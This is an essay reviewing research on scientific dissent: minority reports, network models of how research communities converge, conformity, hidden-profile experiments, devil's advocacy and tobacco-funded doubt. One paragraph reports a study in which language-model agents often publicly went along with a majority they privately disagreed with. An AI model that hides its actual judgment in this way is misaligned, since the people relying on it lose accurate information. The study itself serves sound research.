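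The NIH consensus program also allowed minority reports, and its panels produced only three alongside more than 160 consensus reports. Dang cites this as evidence that allowing minority reports doesn't lead to many of them, but it may also show how few dissenters the panels contained. NIH chose panelists with no stake in the topic, which probably excluded most of the committed opponents whom Beatty and Moore consider necessary. Dissent can also become more common over time, as it did on the Supreme Court, which was usually unanimous until the 1940s and is now divided in most of its decisions.

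Dang responds to the worry about fringe views by arguing that a group whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth is unlikely to produce a fringe report, and can work out together which objections are legitimate. This answer relies heavily on whoever chose the members. It also lets the majority judge its own critics, and a panel of American geologists in the 1930s might well have dismissed continental drift as fringe.

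Elite capture is the most serious of the three worries. It occurs when powerful people take over something meant for everyone, as a tobacco company might by using a minority report to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Dang's main safeguard is to have both sides sign their reports. Signatures help readers who go on to check who paid the signers, but other readers will just see two reports. Dang accepts that minority reports may not suit every group and that they work only in a community that special interests have not already captured. (How to tell harmful dissent from useful dissent is a separate dispute.)

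### Who decides what goes on the record

Recording dissent automatically is one way to limit the majority's control. Serota and O'Doherty (2022), in *The Discursive Functions of Deliberative Voting*, studied a weekend meeting in Halifax, Canada, where 24 members of the public made 16 recommendations on funding cancer drugs. They voted on each one with handheld devices, choosing yes, no or abstain. The facilitator then asked those who had voted no or abstained to explain why, and the organizers sent the votes and reasons to policymakers. Some had objected because of a basic difference in values, while others only wanted more precise wording.

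A scientific panel could easily copy this rule and let any member who votes no add a signed page. But facilitators and organizers would still shape which views the group hears and how it understands the issue, as Serota and O'Doherty stress. Van Bouwel and Van Oudheusden (2017), in *Beyond Consensus?*, point out that a meta-consensus also covers who may take part, what they may discuss and when they stop. They want participants to be able to challenge these rules. Otherwise a panel could record every member's dissent and still miss the most important objection because nobody invited the person who held it.

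Agreement about what the question is can result from manipulation. When Australians debated whether to become a republic, monarchists joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in attacking the proposed model as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this is why voters initially saw the issue as a choice between elitist and non-elitist options. After a group of citizens had discussed it at length, they divided mainly over whether to have a republic or a monarchy.

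### Whether readers can use two reports

The court analogy is weakest when applied to readers. A majority opinion of the Supreme Court is binding, so nobody has to weigh it against the dissent to find out what the law is. No such rule applies to two scientific reports, and someone who reads both may conclude only that the experts disagree. Dang cites Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014), who found that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. Dang's proposal is for reasonable readers and doesn't aim to persuade people who distrust science, which is a fair limit on a philosophical argument, but a ministry has to write for everyone.

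Concealing dissent also has drawbacks. Van Bouwel and Van Oudheusden argue that if the public expects scientists to be unanimous, interested parties gain more from stirring up controversy, and even slight doubt about a claimed consensus can damage trust. None of this evidence compares a published minority report with a split that the public discovers later, the comparison that would be most useful to a panel chair.

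Beatty and Moore's proposal gives readers one position to act on, which is part of what the court analogy lacks. The screening panel could state that position first, with the eight-to-four vote beside it, and then give the minority's reasons. The count matters because two reports of equal length can make an eleven-to-one split look even.

Other researchers are probably the readers best able to use the second report. *The consensus paradox* (Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, 2010) argues that deliberation aims at agreement, but that reaching it tends to hinder further rational discussion. If the recent screening trial still shows no benefit ten years later, researchers could learn from a signed minority report who had expected this and why.

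## Do communities that agree quickly settle on the wrong theory?

A signed minority report is useful to later researchers only if some of them keep testing the minority's view. Kevin Zollman, one of the philosophers behind the independence thesis, thinks ulcer researchers stopped testing a good theory too soon.

In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria caused peptic ulcers. Others blamed excess acid at almost the same time, and on Zollman's account both theories had supporters for decades. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, while antacids, which doctors first used successfully in 1915, relieved patients' symptoms. For a 1954 paper, Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people, found no bacteria living there, and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination. But he used a stain that shows the ulcer bacterium poorly. A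 silver stain would have shown it, but was an unusual choice for stomach tissue at the time.

The few people who persisted made little headway. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully, but no journal would publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that ulcers came back when patients stopped their acid treatment. The next year Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacteria.

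Zollman doesn't think anyone behaved badly. Each researcher who read Palmer had a good reason to drop the bacterial theory, and the decision would have looked wise if the acid theory had been true. He thinks the trouble was that Palmer's study convinced so many people at once. If fewer researchers had read it, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

### How a run of bad luck can end the testing

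Zollman (2007) used a model from economics to show how this could happen. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who choose between two drugs:

1. Every doctor knows that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, say 51% or 49%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
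2. Doctors who are more than 50% confident give the new drug to their next 1,000 patients. The rest give the old one.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. All the doctors update their confidence by Bayes' rule. They multiply the odds that the new drug is better by the probability of the results if it is better, divided by their probability if it is worse. Then the next round begins.

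Doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is prescribing it. If they all wrongly stop, no more evidence arrives and the mistake is permanent.

Suppose the new drug is better, and two of six doctors, Ana and Ben, are each 60% confident of this. The other four are below 50%. Ana gives the new drug to 1,000 patients, and only 490 recover. She had about an 11% chance of a result that bad. That number of recoveries is about 2.2 times as likely if the new drug is worse, so her confidence falls to 40% and she goes back to the old drug. Ben also gives the new drug to 1,000 patients, and 500 recover, which is equally likely either way, so his own results leave him at 60%.

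In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, so Ben sees Ana's. He also drops to 40%, the four doubters become more doubtful, and nobody ever tests the new drug again. In a cycle, the doctors form a ring and each sees only their two neighbors' results. If Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of the ring, he never sees her unlucky results. He keeps prescribing the new drug, and if his later results are closer to its true success rate, they can persuade his neighbors and eventually Ana.

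In one replication with ten researchers and success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the cycle reached the right answer about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%, but the cycle took longer.

Stubbornness has a similar effect. In a later version of the model, researchers can believe in any success rate, and they differ in how much evidence it takes to move them. Two doctors might both start out expecting a 60% success rate, one as firmly as if three of five patients had recovered and the other as firmly as if 3,000 of 5,000 had. After seeing Ana's results, the first expects 49% and gives up on the drug, while the second expects 58% and keeps using it. A community of stubborn researchers can therefore share all their results without abandoning a good drug after one bad run.

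Combining the two can delay agreement too long. When each researcher sees few results and is barely swayed by them, the community can still be divided after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that communities benefit from transient diversity, in which rival views last long enough to be tested before researchers agree.

### How often the effect appears

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each, and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard. Zollman's success rates of 50% and 50.1% are very hard to tell apart. Researchers would have to test the new drug on about a million patients before the expected gap was twice the standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out chance. If the gap were three percentage points, they would need about 1,100.

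The table shows the cycle's advantage in simulations with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round.

| Researchers | Gap between success rates | Cycle's advantage in reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 points | about 8 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points | about 1 point |
| 6 | 1 point | about 2 points |
| 6 | 3 points | none |

Large groups benefit less from the cycle because their pooled results are rarely misleading. The cycle also delays their agreement more. With 100 researchers, the complete network took 20 rounds on average to agree, and the cycle took 1,977. Smaller samples increase the cycle's advantage because they are misleading more often.

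Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, so limiting communication there slowed the community but didn't make it less accurate. Still, it is a strange remedy, because it deprives researchers of their colleagues' data when data are scarce. A community also can't tell in advance whether it needs the remedy, because that depends on the gap between the theories, which it is still trying to discover.

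Rosenstock and colleagues agree with Zollman that a period of disagreement helps a community avoid rejecting a good theory, at least on hard problems. On easy ones, the network hardly matters. But they think there is always a better remedy than limiting communication, such as collecting more data or having people sometimes test the option they think is worse. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman had already modeled researchers who do such tests. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran that model, the cycle did better than the complete network if researchers tried the less promising option 5% of the time, but worse if they tried it 35% of the time.

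The ulcer case fits the model badly. Ana had bad luck, which more patients would have corrected, but Palmer used the wrong stain and would have got the same result from another thousand patients. Antibiotics were also much better than antacids, since they cured ulcers that antacids only controlled.

The history is also in doubt. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Rosenow had blamed bacteria that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. An operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion seemed to treat ulcers, and doctors increasingly blamed stress and personality. Researchers who did see bacteria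 in ulcerated stomachs usually thought the ulcer had caused them or that they were there by chance.

If this is right, Palmer at most ended the little testing that the theory was still getting. The case is still a good example of a field neglecting the right answer, but it no longer shows that the researchers communicated too well. Radomski and colleagues suspect that better historical examples will be hard to find. Without them, the claim that fast communication harms science rests mostly on simulations.

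### Conformity and polarization

The doctors in Zollman's model care only about what works. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor add a desire to match their colleagues. Each doctor scores an option by taking its expected success rate, adding an amount *k* for every colleague who chose it in the last round, and subtracting *k* for every colleague who chose the other.

Suppose a doctor expects the old drug to work 50% of the time and the new one 56%, but five colleagues use the old drug and only one uses the new. With *k* at 0.01, the old drug scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 and the new one 0.56 − 0.04 = 0.52. The doctor prescribes the old drug despite believing the new one is better, and so produces no evidence that might change anyone's mind.

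In random networks of ten, with two options that succeeded 50% and 55% of the time, groups without this pressure settled on the better option in 96% of runs. With *k* at 0.1, they did so in 55%. Everyone ended up choosing the same option in 99% of the runs with *k* at 0.1, but everyone also believed it was the better option in only about 16%.

More options made matters worse. With five options and strong conformity, groups found the best one only 19% of the time, about as often as by picking at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time.

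Weatherall and O'Connor think conformity may help explain the treatment of Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he made student doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and the death rate fell sharply from about 10%, but other doctors rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that conformity isn't the only possible explanation. His theory clashed with what doctors then believed about disease, so they may have needed much more evidence than he had.

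Conformity can also permanently divide a community. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations of two close-knit groups joined by a single link, strong conformity left the groups using different options in 25% to 50% of runs. The person at the link could see that the other group's option was better but kept following their own group. Their earlier model produced lasting polarization without any wish to conform. People gave less weight to evidence from colleagues whose beliefs differed from theirs, so each side stopped learning from the other. This kind of disagreement has the drawbacks of diversity without the eventual benefit, because part of the community never adopts the better option.

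### What researchers tell one another

In all these models researchers see one another's data, but in practice they often hear only a colleague's conclusion. Zollman's review *Beliefs and Social Networks* gives an example in which this misleads perfectly rational people. A bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Players take turns to draw three in private and then announce which color they think is more common. Suppose the first three players say red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth players' draws together contain at least as many reds as blues. The second and third announcements add slight evidence for red. The fourth player should therefore say red, as should everyone after them who reasons likewise, and nobody learns about the fourth player's blue marbles. According to Zollman, groups in the laboratory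 largely behave as this model predicts.

In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad tested how much the form of communication matters. Groups of ten simulated scientists gathered evidence for 100 rounds about a true hypothesis. Assaad ran each group in four versions, where members shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs, told one another only "yes" or "no", or did not communicate. When the scientists read the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best and averaging came second. Only the yes-or-no groups ever agreed on the wrong answer.

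They did so because in every round each scientist counted a neighbor's opinion as a new experiment. If experiments give the right result 60% of the time, eight neighbors saying "no" lowers the odds a scientist gives the hypothesis by a factor of about 26, while the scientist's own positive result raises them by a factor of only 1.5. Real scientists are presumably less naive about repeated opinions, but a panel whose members exchange votes without reasons runs some of the same risk.

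The ranking changed when some scientists misread the evidence. If the evidence was also weak, sharing it was worse than not communicating, because more data pushed the scientists who undervalued it further in the wrong direction. Averaging then worked best because the scientists' errors partly canceled out.

Assaad's scientists keep experimenting whatever they believe, so sharing unlucky results can't end the research as it does in Zollman's model. This is probably the main reason full sharing looks so much better in Assaad's model. Evidence is useful in both models, but they differ in whether it will keep coming, which an observer of a real field can check.

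*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops another assumption, that scientists who see the same evidence will rank the theories in the same way. Its simulated scientists search a landscape with many peaks, like the one in Wu's model, but each scores the approaches by their own standards. For example, a climate scientist who wants global averages might try a detailed regional model and discard it as too slow, even though it is just what a colleague studying one region needs. If the first scientist reports only successes, the colleague won't hear about the regional model.

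Scientists with identical standards again did better in a cycle than in a complete network. Those with differing standards did better in a complete network, and did best when everyone told everyone else about every approach they had tried, including the ones they rejected. In the main simulations, communities with differing standards outperformed those with identical standards once scientists differed on roughly 30% of the judgments that went into a score.

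Michelini and Osorio measure success by how satisfied the scientists are by their own standards, and the scientists usually end up with different approaches. Their result is therefore a good argument for publishing failed attempts, but we can infer little from it about a factual question with one right answer, such as what causes ulcers.

### Experiments with people

Experiments with human networks have had conflicting results. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes one by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which teams of six built new technologies out of earlier ones. Teams whose members could all see every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to reach them, because small subgroups followed different paths and later combined what they had found. Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert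 Goldstone reported a similar advantage for less connected groups in 2008. But in 2012 Mason and Duncan Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems.

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, a team that explored too little at the start lost options it would need later, so early agreement was especially harmful. Mason, Jones and Goldstone found that less connected networks did better on problems that required a lot of exploration. On easier problems, a group gains more from spreading a good answer quickly.

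Unlike most simulated agents, people also don't copy one another by a fixed rule. In Mason and Watts's experiment, how much people explored depended partly on their network. If well-connected people keep trying new things, the group can share good answers without losing its variety, much like the researchers who tested the less promising option 35% of the time. Zollman cites other experiments in which the amount of imitation varied over time and between settings. So it seems unwise to predict a scientific field's behavior from its network alone.

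### When everyone consults the same AI

A field can also lose variety because its members take advice from the same source. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 researchers who each made 20 yes-or-no choices about how to do their research. An AI system could advise on ten of the choices. In the simplest version, its advice to everyone who asked was to copy those ten choices from whoever was currently doing best.

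This uniform advice reduced the diversity of research strategies by 25% on average. It sped up progress at first but improved the final result only under narrow conditions. The ten choices had to be largely independent of the other ten, and researchers did best when they asked for advice only moderately often. Researchers who could explore few choices on their own gained more from the advice. When they could explore 15 of the 20, the early gains often turned into losses because the community had settled too soon.

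Advice did better when the AI personalized it by finding the one change, among the ten choices, that would most improve a particular researcher's strategy. Communities that used this advice made gains on a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use they kept as much diversity as communities without AI, or slightly more. Copying a researcher chosen at random from the top tenth helped only when the two sets of choices were nearly independent.

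The personalized system has an unrealistic advantage because it is given the outcome of every possible change for every researcher, although Fazelpour and colleagues found that adding some errors made it only slightly worse. The uniform system is limited to passing on what some researcher has already found, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when an AI system discovers new approaches itself.

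### Ways to keep rival theories in play

Wu and O'Connor compare ways to keep a field testing rival theories for long enough. Many factors that delay agreement in models are ones nobody would want to encourage. Mild confirmation bias, like stubbornness, helps by delaying agreement. In one of Wu's models, a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's results, while the marginalized group learns from everyone. The dominant group then takes longer to settle, and the marginalized group benefits from the extra testing and reaches the truth more often. Companies that read published research but keep their own results secret benefit in a similar way.

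Delaying agreement also does harm. Patients receive worse treatments while doctors go on testing them, and some communities never agree at all. Wu and O'Connor therefore reject general limits on communication and don't recommend encouraging bias or stubbornness. They would prefer funders to spend most of their money on the leading theory and a smaller share on its rivals. Where experts disagree about which rivals are promising, a funder could choose among the acceptable proposals by lottery. Long-term grants could protect laboratories that work on unpopular approaches, and researchers who do such work might deserve extra pay or credit, unless competition for prizes already rewards them enough, as in Kitcher's model. Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share their research, perhaps after a set period, and fields to promote work by researchers whom others tend to ignore.

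Funding seems the best of these remedies for the problem in Zollman's model, because it lets researchers learn from each other's results without all testing the same treatment. Ben could read Ana's results, lose confidence in the new drug, and still have a grant to try it on another thousand patients.

In medicine, doctors may ethically enroll patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. While experts are divided, funders can pay each side to test the treatment it prefers. But once nearly all experts have turned against a treatment, it may be wrong to keep testing it, even if there is a small chance that they are mistaken.

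Wu and O'Connor do see a use for temporary isolation. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project each produced an image of a black hole from the same data, using different methods, before meeting to compare results. The images were similar, and the teams could be more confident in them because no team could have copied another's mistakes.

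## Does dissent improve group decisions? The experiments

The Event Horizon Telescope teams worked separately before comparing their images. When people with different views discuss a problem together, they may correct one another's mistakes, or they may just talk until the majority wins. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested which happens, mostly by giving small groups problems whose answers the experimenters know.

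### How a group can miss what its members know

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes three people choosing between options A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favor A and four favor B, but no one starts with all of them.

| | Facts favoring A | Facts favoring B |
|---|---|---|
| Member X knows | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Y knows | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
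| Member Z knows | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| The group knows | all seven | all four |

Each group member knows three facts that favor option A and four that favor option B, so each prefers B. They can discover that A is better only by pooling what they know. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

Pooling is hard because any of the three members can mention a fact they all know, but only one can mention a fact that nobody else knows. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, which gives it no reason to change its mind. If the chance is 60%, the group hears an average of 4.5 facts for A and 3.7 for B, so a more thorough discussion can change the result.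 People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which makes the facts for A that only one member knows even less likely to come up.

Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose a student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, and each of the two rivals had four. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose A. When each student read all of A's weaknesses but only two of the eight strengths, 18% did. The seven groups that still chose A all had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion, so they may not have discovered anything by talking. Afterward, the students in these conditions remembered more of the winner's strengths than before, although most had known those strengths from the start.

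Other researchers have repeated the result many times. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The figure is probably a ratio of odds. If so, and if fully informed groups succeed 80% of the time, groups facing a hidden profile would succeed about 33%.

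Larger groups typically talk for longer but spend more of the discussion on what everyone already knows. This may be because, by the calculation above, a fact that everyone in a group of twelve knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact that one person knows still has only a 30% chance.

### When the members disagree beforehand

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help because people who have to argue should share more of what they know. They gave some groups information meant to split them between the two weaker candidates. Of these groups, 12% chose A, the strongest candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose information mostly favored one weaker candidate. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test was poor because students often didn't form the preferences the information was meant to produce. By a later count, at most 15 of the 57 groups in the experiment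 had the intended pattern.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) solved this problem by asking students for their preferences before forming the groups. Groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But in the hidden-profile groups, each member saw three strengths and three weaknesses for C, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each rival. The researchers told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best, and required them to decide unanimously. The table gives the results for the 135 groups they analyzed.

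| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 | 100% |

The 12 groups in the second row are a difficult case for Solomon's proposal to combine independent judgments instead of deliberating. None of their members had chosen C at first, so no way of counting first choices would have produced it, and the groups found the answer only by talking.

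The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, while those that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group, the members announced matching preferences and chose a pilot without mentioning a single fact. Members of divided groups were also more willing to repeat facts that counted against their own favorite. When nobody was right at the start, the more intense discussion statistically accounted for most of the benefit of disagreement. Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two succeeded about as often as groups in which all three preferred different candidates.

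The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain than the percentages suggest. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen C, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The benefit of having one member who is right is much better supported. This benefit is a bit surprising, because that member knew no more than the others and couldn't have proved the case for C on their own.

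Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues found similar results in an earlier experiment, *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001). Groups of three had to choose a professor from three candidates. None of the groups that agreed beforehand chose the best candidate, compared with 5% of groups with a single dissenter and half of the groups whose members each preferred a different candidate. But in that last kind of group, one member must have preferred the best candidate from the start, so the result can't show that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong. In a partial replication, *Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) found that dissent improved decisions when groups discussed in their own way, although dissent also made members favor information that suited their own preferences.

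A chair choosing a panel doesn't know who is right, but can make it more likely that someone on the panel is. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried out their materials, 11% of students who saw partial information preferred C. A random group of three such students would include at least one supporter of C about 29% of the time, and a group of twelve about 75% of the time. Raising the chance that someone is right may be the more important reason to want a range of views on a panel, though a lone supporter among twelve would face a much larger majority than anyone did in the experiment.

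### Real and assigned dissenters

When all the available experts agree, the chair can only get disagreement by assigning someone to object. The Catholic Church assigned a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood from 1587 until it abolished the traditional position in 1983.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that assigned objections work as well as real ones. Her doubts grew out of research on minority influence, the effect that a few dissenters have on a majority. Serge Moscovici proposed in 1980 that people who face a minority view check the evidence for both sides. Nemeth added that they think more widely, considering options that neither side has proposed. In *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude that dissent has this effect even if the dissenter is wrong and even if the others don't value the dissenter.

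Nemeth describes two experiments on assigned dissent in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favored a low sum, below $150,000. Each participant then saw arguments that appeared to come from the other three but were written in advance by the experimenters. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high sum. Participants read the same arguments whether they believed this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

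Afterward the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original position. The objections seem to have given them practice defending it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the other experiment, which tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, secretly working for the experimenters, typed objections from a script. Some participants thought the objections were sincere. Others thought the member was playing devil's advocate. Of these, some didn't know the member's own view, some thought the member agreed with the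 majority, and some thought the member believed the objections.

The participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Only those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. None of the three versions of the devil's advocate made a significant difference, even the one in which everyone knew that the advocate believed the position being argued.

Nemeth suggests that a role-player doesn't show the courage of someone who disagrees openly. Listeners also can't tell what the role-player believes, and they have little reason to try to persuade someone who is only acting. The last explanation seems to fit the results best, because an argument that neither side can win is easy to treat as a performance. If so, a chair who thanks a sincere critic for "playing devil's advocate" may weaken the criticism.

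These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they were right. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that creative solutions aren't necessarily better. They also note that people may respond differently to a dissenting opinion when they read it alone than when they argue about it in a group. Nemeth's participants discussed the problems only through on-screen messages, many of which were scripted.

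### Criticism as a procedure

Management researchers have studied assigned dissent as a way of organizing a whole meeting. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup presents a proposal, and another looks for every fault in its assumptions and reasoning. The critic doesn't have to offer an alternative. The group then revises the proposal until it withstands the criticisms, or drops it.

In dialectical inquiry, one side sets out a plan and the assumptions behind it, and the other must build a counter-plan on opposite assumptions. For example, if one side proposes screening everyone over 50 because it assumes that early treatment saves lives, the other might assume that modern treatment works equally well later and propose spending the money on treatment instead. The two sides debate, work out which assumptions have survived, and base their recommendation on those.

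In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using either procedure with groups that simply aimed for consensus on a business problem. Both procedures produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept the decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, showing that such techniques improve group decisions.

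It is less clear which procedure is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared them in 25 groups working on a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*).

Devil's advocacy can also help with hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using it made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Devil's advocacy may help less when the best option is more deeply hidden. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related procedure in which members act as advocates for the options. It brought out more information than free discussion did, but groups did not make significantly better decisions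 as they gained experience.

These results look inconsistent with Nemeth's mostly because the studies tested different things. The management researchers compared assigned criticism with no criticism, and judged the group's final plan. Nemeth also compared assigned criticism with sincere criticism, and counted the ideas that individuals had afterward. A procedure could improve a plan just by making people go through its assumptions one by one, even if nobody finds the critic inspiring. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also raise the possibility that the structure of the meeting, rather than the dissent, explains the benefit. A panel without real dissenters is therefore probably better off with a devil's advocate than without one, but that is a poor reason to exclude real dissenters.

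### When dissenters keep quiet

In *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001), Carsten De Dreu and Michael West found that workplace teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only when members took a large part in the team's decisions. The study provides useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but it relied on members' own ratings of how much dissent there had been. People in a successful team may remember its arguments more fondly, and a team that innovates a lot also has more to argue about.

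Researchers can measure withheld dissent more easily in AI agents than in people, because they can ask an agent for a private answer at every step. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, did this with teams of four or five agents running on nine language models. They recorded how often agents who privately disagreed with the majority went along with it in public. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over the team only if this withholding rate is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). Here *a* is how often agents who go along with the majority also adopt its answer in private, and *γ* is the rate at which agents who see dissent switch to the right answer, minus the rate at which they switch away from it. If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 55%. On hidden-profile and medical tasks, the further withholding rose above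 the limit, the less discussion improved on a simple vote, though the pattern was unclear on a set of multi-step questions. Telling the agents to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed increased the benefit of discussion, and forcing them always to follow the majority nearly removed it. Forcing them never to withhold helped only one of the four models tested, because agents running on the other three already gave the same answers in private as in public. Candor wasn't enough when agents had already adopted the majority's answer or when they shared mainly the evidence that supported their own, as reasoning models tended to do. The private answers may not be beliefs, and people may behave differently.

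### From student groups to expert panels

Hidden profiles affect professionals as well as students. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites research in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to misdiagnose a patient when the important information was spread among the members. But a case meeting differs from a scientific panel, because much of what a doctor knows about a patient is not written down, whereas scientists publish most of their evidence.

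If all twelve screening specialists have read every trial, they resemble the 19 fully informed groups, which had no hidden facts to uncover. In practice they will know somewhat different things. A radiologist may know that new scanners find tumors the old ones missed, and a statistician may have noticed that one trial lost track of many of its patients. But nobody knows how often pooling such facts would reverse a panel's view. The experimenters chose which facts to hide so that every member would be misled. Outside the laboratory, the facts each expert knows privately may often support the same conclusion as the facts they share, and pooling them would then only make the panel more confident.

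The pilots were also much easier to compare than scientific studies. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues selected 40 strengths and weaknesses that other students had rated as clearly good or bad and about equally important, so a group that pooled them could find the answer more or less by counting. The experts in the Bendectin cases could have pooled every study and still disagreed, because they disputed how much weight animal studies deserved. These experiments are therefore good evidence that disagreement brings out information, but weak evidence that it helps people judge information they already have.

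A group may also behave differently when it knows that a question has an answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave students a murder mystery. They told some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others that they did not. When important clues were known to only one member each, the groups told that they had enough evidence were more likely to solve the case. A panel on an open question is more like the groups told that they had too little, so it may settle for a shared impression sooner than the students choosing a pilot did.

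Other differences could help or hurt a panel of experts. The students choosing a pilot had to rely on memory because the experimenters collected their notes, whereas a panel can consult the studies during discussion. Experts also often know one another. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) found that groups containing people who knew each other did better than strangers when the clues were unshared, but worse when everyone had the same clues. However, experts may have a grant or a reputation to protect, so a specialist with an unpublished result that weakens their own theory has a reason to stay silent. *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera) points out that group members often have competitive motives, which the classic experiments left out.

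A chair could still apply a lesson from the experiments with little effort by asking each specialist, before the first meeting, to write down a provisional answer and any evidence the others may not have seen. The chair would then know whether the panel really disagreed, and could make sure the less familiar evidence was discussed. If the members know the same facts and differ only in how they weigh them, longer discussion is less likely to help, and the chair may do better to report the split.

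## When dissent damages inquiry

The students choosing a pilot all wanted to find the best one, but in some scientific disputes, one side would rather keep the question open. Manufactured dissent is disagreement that someone produces or amplifies to serve an outside interest. The best-known example is the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Oreskes and Conway (2011) reconstructed the campaign from documents that came out in lawsuits against the industry.

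### Paying for doubt

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published the article "Cancer by the Carton". The next year researchers found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. The heads of six US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and in December 1953 they agreed to use science to counter the scientific evidence against smoking. They set up a research committee under a prominent geneticist. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet stressing favorable studies, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. In a 1969 memo, an executive described doubt as "our product".

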